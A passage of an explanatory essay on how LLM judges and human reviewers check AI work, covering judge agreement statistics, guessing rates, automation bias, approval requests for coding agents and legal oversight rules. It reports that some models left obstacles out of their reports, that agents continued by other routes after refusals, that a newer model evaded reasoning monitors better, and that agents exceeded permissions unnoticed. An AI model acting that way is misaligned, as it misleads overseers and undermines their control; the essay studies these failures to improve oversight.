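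Long lists of faults did not solve the problem either. The agents Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each suggested about 21 or 22 points per proposal, but Fable's points met almost 50% more criteria than Astra's. Agents that suggested more points also tended to contradict more of the experts' decisions.

The agents worked without a question set, so these results show how much unaided AI reviewers miss but not how much questions would help. An experiment could test this by giving half the agents a few generic questions, such as "What happens if only part of this succeeds?", and comparing the omissions each half finds. Even with questions, the agents would probably miss some omissions because they lacked the background. They did worst on faults in a proposal's scope and rationale, meeting 11.1% of those criteria. Projects often record such reasoning in earlier discussions, but consulting those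 discussions accounted for only 6% to 16% of the agents' actions.

### How closely judges agree with people

*SLR-Eval* also used LLM judges to decide whether an agent's list met each criterion. To test them, two people independently worked through the same 852 decisions. A single LLM judgment agreed with a person on 89.9% of the criteria on average, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (89.6%).

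Careful preparation of the criteria probably helped. Each was a self-contained yes-or-no question, and people had compared all 1,709 drafts with the experts' discussion and changed or removed 412. The judges also only had to decide whether a list contained a given point, which is much easier than thinking of the point.

The judges' combined verdict matched the people's on 95.8% of the criteria where the two people agreed. These were presumably the clearer cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how the judges handled the difficult ones.

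A high percentage can also mislead when nearly everything passes. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people and three models judged 24 explanations of why a program had failed. The accuracy in the table is the share of individual human votes that each model matched, averaged across the three models.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models | Models' accuracy |
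|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the models are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. But a program that passed every explanation without reading it would have matched the human votes 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time on the four criteria, slightly better than the models' average on each. Because the people rejected so few explanations, this test cannot establish whether the models could tell good ones from bad ones. A better test would have included more explanations with known faults.

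The figure for brevity is low partly because the question was vague. The 12 people were not unanimous on any explanation, and they rated this criterion the hardest to apply. "Is it under 150 words?" would have been easier to answer, though 150 words might be the wrong limit.

In the legal study, three models and three law students rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had carried out each step. The models agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models consistently followed a shared pattern that differed from human judgment.

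The students' alpha of 0.09 understates how much they agreed. Most of their ratings were 4 or 5, and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly all the ratings are alike. The narrow range of ratings would also have weakened the correlations between the models and the students. The models did not agree more than the students on everything, and their alpha for conciseness was only 0.08. Still, an editor who receives the same answer from three models should not treat it as three independent opinions.

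An AI judge that always marks 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with people and still give the wrong scores, as Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Judge's Verdict*. They therefore tested 54 models for both correlation and agreement, using 1,994 answers that three people had also graded. The correlation test was passed by 36 models, and 27 passed both tests. Unlike a reviewer of a new proposal, the graders had a correct answer to compare each response with.

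Nearly all these tests used English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in a language other than English or in several languages. Many of the papers relied on a single model, and researchers tended to trust its judgments too much.

### How pooled ratings can flatter a judge

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one, usually the median or mean, and measure how well an LLM judge agrees with it. They then compare that agreement with how well the people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison favours the judge.

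Suppose three people give a piece of code 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and the judge gives it a 3. The judge matches the median, while no two people match each other. But the person who gave a 3 also matches the median. Combining ratings cancels out some individual quirks, so the median is easier to match than another person's rating. A fair comparison would measure each person against the median of the others.

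He and colleagues did this with ratings from earlier studies. In one, nine students had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were.

| Comparison | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.23 |
| LLM judge with the students' median | 0.28 |
| Each student with the median of the other eight | 0.40 |

The judge seems to have done better than the students in the first two rows but worse in the third. With only 124 pieces of code, the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 is not significant. Across all three studies, however, the original judges did worse than the fair human comparison on every criterion, in most cases by a significant margin.

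AI judges can also seem to do especially well on the items that people dispute most. This is partly because researchers choose items on which the human ratings differ, which guarantees low agreement among those raters but has no such effect on the judge. He et al. tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. On disputed summaries of code, this person also appeared to beat the other raters, by a wider margin than GPT-4 Turbo did.

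Newer models did not clearly improve the results. He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several AI agents. Each beat the original judges in at most four of nine comparisons. The single models all gave overall grades using the original studies' instructions, so the paper does not show whether a checklist would have helped them.

*SLR-Eval* avoids the main problem because it pairs a single LLM judgment with one person's decision and compares that pair with a pair of decisions made by two people.

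### Why "unknown" has to be an option

CheckEval accepts only "yes" or "no". If a summary contains no names, neither answer fits a question about whether names are spelled correctly, and a "yes" raises the score without reason. Furuhashi and colleagues let their judges answer "n/a" when a question did not apply. That option does not cover cases where the question applies but the judge cannot find the answer.

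Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking them factual questions. Its guessing rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), also from Artificial Analysis, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

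Suppose the online shop's agent fills in 100 briefs that ask whether any accounts are under a legal hold, but it can't see the lawyers' list. If the form accepts only "yes" or "no", all 100 answers will be guesses. If the form also accepts "unknown" and these rates carried over, a model with a 59% rate would still guess in 59 briefs, and a model with a 4% rate would guess in four. The form therefore needs the "unknown" option, but some models would still guess often.

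These rates may not apply to document review, because recalling a fact is different from checking a document. A model might decline more readily when it can see that a file is missing. The rates also do not measure how often a model declines a question it could have answered correctly, which matters because a reviewer that answers "unknown" to everything is useless. An organisation could measure both unsupported answers and unnecessary "unknowns" by testing the model on some briefs where the files contain the answer and others where they do not.

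If the brief has a space for the date of the lawyers' list, the manager can treat a "yes" or "no" answer without that date as "unknown".

### Agreement on incomplete criteria

All the agreement figures above are for a given set of criteria, so they don't show whether the criteria are complete. If none of the shop's questions concerned legal holds, nine LLM judges and two data managers could agree on every answer about the deletion, and the shop would still destroy evidence.

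Checking the questions one by one does not solve this, because it cannot reveal a missing question. In the CheckEval study, people approved more than 90% of the questions that the model had added, but they were judging whether each one was suitable.

Furuhashi and colleagues compared 116 questions written by people with 158 written by GPT-4o for the same tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much a list can miss. By their counts, 49 of the human questions (42%) had no equivalent among GPT-4o's, and 54 of GPT-4o's (34%) had no equivalent among the human ones. Many of the questions that only people wrote concerned the format of the answer, so GPT-4o's omissions may often have been minor. Both lists may also have left out some of the same things.

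*SLR-Eval* has the same limit, although its criteria come from long discussions between experts. An agent gets no credit for finding a real fault that the experts overlooked. The researchers chose this rule because they had no reliable way to judge such points, and it is fairer than penalising them. The scores therefore measure how much of the experts' review an agent reproduced, rather than how many of the proposal's faults it found.

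A more direct test would be to plant faults that the question writer does not know about and count how many the judge reports. The judge would need a place to report them, such as a final question about other problems.

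## People reviewing AI outputs with a brief

LLM judges can check far more work than people can, but a person often still makes the decision. A radiographer decides whether a bone is broken, a developer decides whether to let a coding agent run a command, and the online shop's data manager approves or rejects the deletion of 40,000 accounts. These reviewers overlook things for the usual reasons, and reviewing an AI's work adds some further difficulties.

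One difficulty in reviewing AI outputs is volume, since an agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Another is that an AI writes fluently whether or not its work is sound, so a reviewer cannot treat clumsy prose as a sign of carelessness, as an editor might with a manuscript. The AI that did the work may also have filled in the brief, and anything it overlooked while working will probably be missing from its answers too.

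Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes reviewers less likely to notice the gap. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely assess each piece of AI advice and instead form a general idea of how competent the AI is. This saves effort and works well when the AI is right, but the purpose of a review is to catch the cases where it is wrong. In the research they summarise, people with AI advice usually did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

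### A checklist for X-rays read with AI

Only one of the medical checklist studies described so far involved AI advice. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, 14 radiographers with an average of 20 years' experience read five sets of bone and joint X-rays. A heat map showed which part of the image the AI had focused on. They then read the same sets again with the heat map and a checklist covering soft tissues, bones and joints, normal variations and the AI's output.

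Accuracy stayed the same for 11 radiographers and fell for three, one of whom went from four correct diagnoses to two. The group got 51 of 70 diagnoses right before the checklist and 47 after it. Each radiographer had only five examinations, so one changed answer moves a person's score by 20 percentage points.

The fall could easily be due to chance. The researchers report *p* = 0.57, but they used a test for separate groups of people, and here the same people gave both sets of answers. Three people changed, all in the same direction. A test of whether people who change are equally likely to improve or get worse gives *p* = 0.25.

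Nobody reread the X-rays without the checklist, so rereading alone may have made people doubt a correct answer, as it sometimes did when cardiology fellows rechecked heart traces.

The choice of X-rays is an even bigger problem. The AI was right on only 57.1% of the available clinical images, but the researchers used only images on which it was right. A checklist that discourages people from relying too much on AI is most useful when the AI is wrong. The checklist could still have helped radiographers correct their own 19 initial wrong diagnoses, but it did not.

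Confidence rose for six people, fell for six and stayed the same for two, according to the paper's table (the text mentions only five rises). All three people whose accuracy fell also became less confident. Nine of the 14 said the checklist was more useful than the AI, but only one chose the checklist's AI section as the most useful part, and 11 thought that section needed the most improvement.

### Thinking before accepting advice

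Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

The AI's mistakes were omissions. It failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, left it off its list of what was on the plate and suggested replacing another ingredient. Participants could see the missing ingredient in the photograph and in the menu they chose from, so they were in much the same position as a reviewer who has an incomplete brief and the evidence that would show what is missing.

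Some participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: choosing an answer before seeing the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it. Each participant tried two of the conditions.

| Average result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs to prompt thinking |
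|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice right away chose the right ingredient about as often as if they had picked at random from the menu of ten. The three designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy and did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait. Some people who answered first probably gave up a correct answer when they saw the AI's incomplete list.

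Across all the meals, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy. If they helped when the AI was wrong, they probably did some harm when it was right. The AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, so the table implies that people found the right ingredient in about 72% of those cases when they saw the advice at once and in about 67% with the other designs. If *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the designs improve accuracy when the gain exceeds the loss:

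(0.27 − 0.08)*q* > (0.72 − 0.67)(1 − *q*)

0.24*q* > 0.05

*q* > 0.21 (approximately)

The threshold is rough because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. But if the loss is real, making people stop and think about every piece of advice would lower accuracy when the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. It could still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes did much more harm than a reviewer's, as they would if evidence were destroyed.

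The designs also slow reviewers down. The study took participants 15 minutes on average, but a 30-second wait before each of 200 approvals would add 100 minutes to a reviewer's day. Participants rated these designs as more complex than advice shown immediately. Across conditions, those who trusted the AI more and liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a review form works.

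Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more when choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI's advice was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant gain. Both groups improved about equally at noticing the missing ingredient, the task most like a reviewer's, with accuracy rising from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for the others.

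None of the designs included a question about the advice. Buçinca and colleagues named checklists as another way to make people think but did not test one. A natural next experiment would be to ask participants, "What is on the plate that the AI has not listed?"

### Explanations as a substitute for checking

A brief an AI fills in resembles an explanation because it gives reasons for the proposal. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people who saw explanations with an AI's recommendations got 74% of their answers right, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations. They also trusted the AI more. Greater trust is welcome when the AI is right, but a reviewer who trusts a well-argued brief has less reason to open the files.

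Explanations might be more useful if they addressed what the reviewer was likely to think. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They compared explanations that only justified the AI's choice with explanations of how it differed from the choice a person would probably make. The second type made people better at making such decisions on their own, with no loss of accuracy while they had the AI's help.

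For the account deletion, such a brief might begin: "You may expect 'inactive' to mean that a customer has not bought anything, but I counted only logins." This points the manager to a specific difference they can check. But the AI has to predict what the manager will think, and both may overlook the legal hold.

### What approval requests show

Developers who use coding agents review AI actions all day, often with much less information than the data manager's brief provides. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

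*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different agents show users when asking for approval. Some ask only whether to allow an action, without giving the user enough information to judge it. Others also explain the risk, show the exact changes to a file or present a plan. In products that people use, most requests are just the raw command on a single line.

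Even an expert may not be able to tell from a command what will happen when it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The developer would have to open the file to find out whether that code installs a program or deletes a folder. The command also doesn't show why the agent wants to run it or whether anybody could undo the result.

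The same study examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative, with a few reports involving both. Because all the reports describe trouble, they do not show how often approval requests prevent damage.

An approval request could include a very short brief stating the action's purpose, the files it would change and how to reverse it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later experiments, that previews of an action's effects lead to closer review and better decisions, not just more confidence. It also proposes that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. If so, requiring a longer form for every action might undo the form's benefit.

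It therefore makes sense to vary the amount of checking with the risk. The study suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning or an additional confirmation if it can't. A developer might then see no request when an agent reads a file, one line before it edits a backed-up file, and a full set of questions before it deletes a customer database.

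Reviewers also need to explain a rejection more fully to an agent than to a human colleague, because agents usually look for another way to complete a task after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests and watched the agent continue by a different route, but didn't know whether it was still staying within the limit. If the data manager rejects the deletion without a reason, the agent might next propose erasing the order histories and keeping the accounts. "Do not remove any of these records until the lawyers have checked them" would rule out both deletions.

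### How often people approve requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic presents the high rate as a sign that approval can become a habit.

The approval rate alone does not show whether people are checking the requests. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, so somebody who approves 97% might be too strict. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. To measure checking, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous.

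Anthropic also ran such a test, according to the website Hyrax. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%) and did no worse in long sessions.

These results are much stronger evidence of poor checking than the approval rate. They suggest that people were missing most dangerous commands from the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Many may not have recognised the danger, like the developers who did not know that MD5 was outdated. Shorter sessions would help only with the decline from 17% to 5%.

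The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier and was announcing that it would replace manual approval by default on several of the company's plans. A system that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so a fair comparison also needs the number of safe commands each reviewer stops. Anthropic states that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Other researchers have found weaknesses in automated review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their permissions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

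Adding a person after the classifier would not help much if that person caught dangerous commands only as often as people did in the test. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If people stopped 13.6% of those, the share missed would fall only to about 9.5%. In practice it might fall less, because the commands that fool a classifier may also be hard for people to recognise.

Users reject 39% of an agent's plans and 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. It is still better to attach a question set to a plan than to a single command, because the plan shows the purpose and scope of the work before the agent starts.

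### Who should write the brief

Agents could fill in a brief for each plan in seconds. The agent that did the work has the best access to some of the answers, such as which records it searched and when. But it may leave out information it has.

OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, its latest models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this result among the main safety findings, along with the finding that the new models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

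An omission like this is hard to notice from the brief. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 10 of every 100 jobs and mentions it in the brief for 7 of them. The other 93 briefs report no obstacle, and 90 of these are correct. A reviewer who checked 10 of the 93 at random would have a 71% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might reasonably decide that further checks were a waste of time.

OpenAI reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that a brief should ask directly, "What did you try that did not work, and what did you do instead?" An agent can still answer falsely, but if it skips the question, the reviewer can see the blank.

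A second model could write the brief or check the first one's answers. It can't detect the missing file from the agent's summary alone. With the log, which records every command and its result, it can find the failed attempt to open the file and compare that with the summary. Mowshowitz reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, but thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. The second model should therefore have the log even if the agent also supplies its reasoning.

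A log would not show the legal hold, because the agent never came across it. A second model might miss the same things as the first, as the 23 agents that reviewed software proposals often did. A model from another company may miss somewhat different things, but it would still need access to the lawyers' files to find the 312 accounts.

The reviewer can also fill in a blank brief. This takes the most time, and people on their own also miss many considerations, as the business students did. But the reviewer may know things that no model has access to, such as a conversation about a lawsuit, and will answer before reading the agent's answers. Answering first doesn't fully protect reviewers from being swayed by the AI, since people in the meal experiment could still change a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

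No experiment seems to compare all three ways of writing a brief. For an important decision, it is probably best to divide the questions between the manager and the agent. The manager would answer the few that could block the proposal, such as whether the shop is free to delete the records. The manager would answer these from the original files, before seeing the agent's answers. The agent would answer the factual questions about what it did, and a second model would compare those answers with the log. Each answer should show who or what supplied it, so that the manager does not mistake the agent's statement for an independent check.

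A test of this arrangement could use three sets of proposals with planted faults. Some faults would be detectable from the agent's log, some only from files the agent could not open, and some only from the reviewer's own knowledge. The test would count the faults that each author's brief revealed, to show where each brief was useful, and record how much time the additional coverage took.

### What the law requires of human reviewers

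Some laws require a person to oversee an AI system or take part in its decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do certain things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but it does not give reviewers a list of questions.

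An organisation could turn these into a short question set:

- What are this system's abilities and limits, and is it behaving unusually?
- Am I relying on its output too readily?
- Am I interpreting the output correctly?
- Should I disregard, override or reverse it in this case?
- Do I need to stop the system, and do I know how?

The second question comes from the article's mention of automation bias. It is probably the least useful as worded, because people who rely too much on an AI may not realise it. "Which of the AI's answers have you checked, and against what?" would be harder to answer without having checked anything. None of the five questions covers what the output leaves out, although a reviewer who understood the system's limits might think of it.

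For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

European data protection law limits decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid these limits by adding a token human approval. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

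The last requirement is hard to meet because a reviewer who reads only an AI-written brief has considered only the data the AI selected. The organisation should at least give reviewers the original files and enough time to use them. Authority alone is not enough either. Developers have full authority to refuse a coding agent's commands, yet people in Anthropic's test stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

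Reviewers can approve an output without checking it. To find out whether they check, an organisation could occasionally give them cases with known faults, in a system where approval would do no harm, and count how many they reject.
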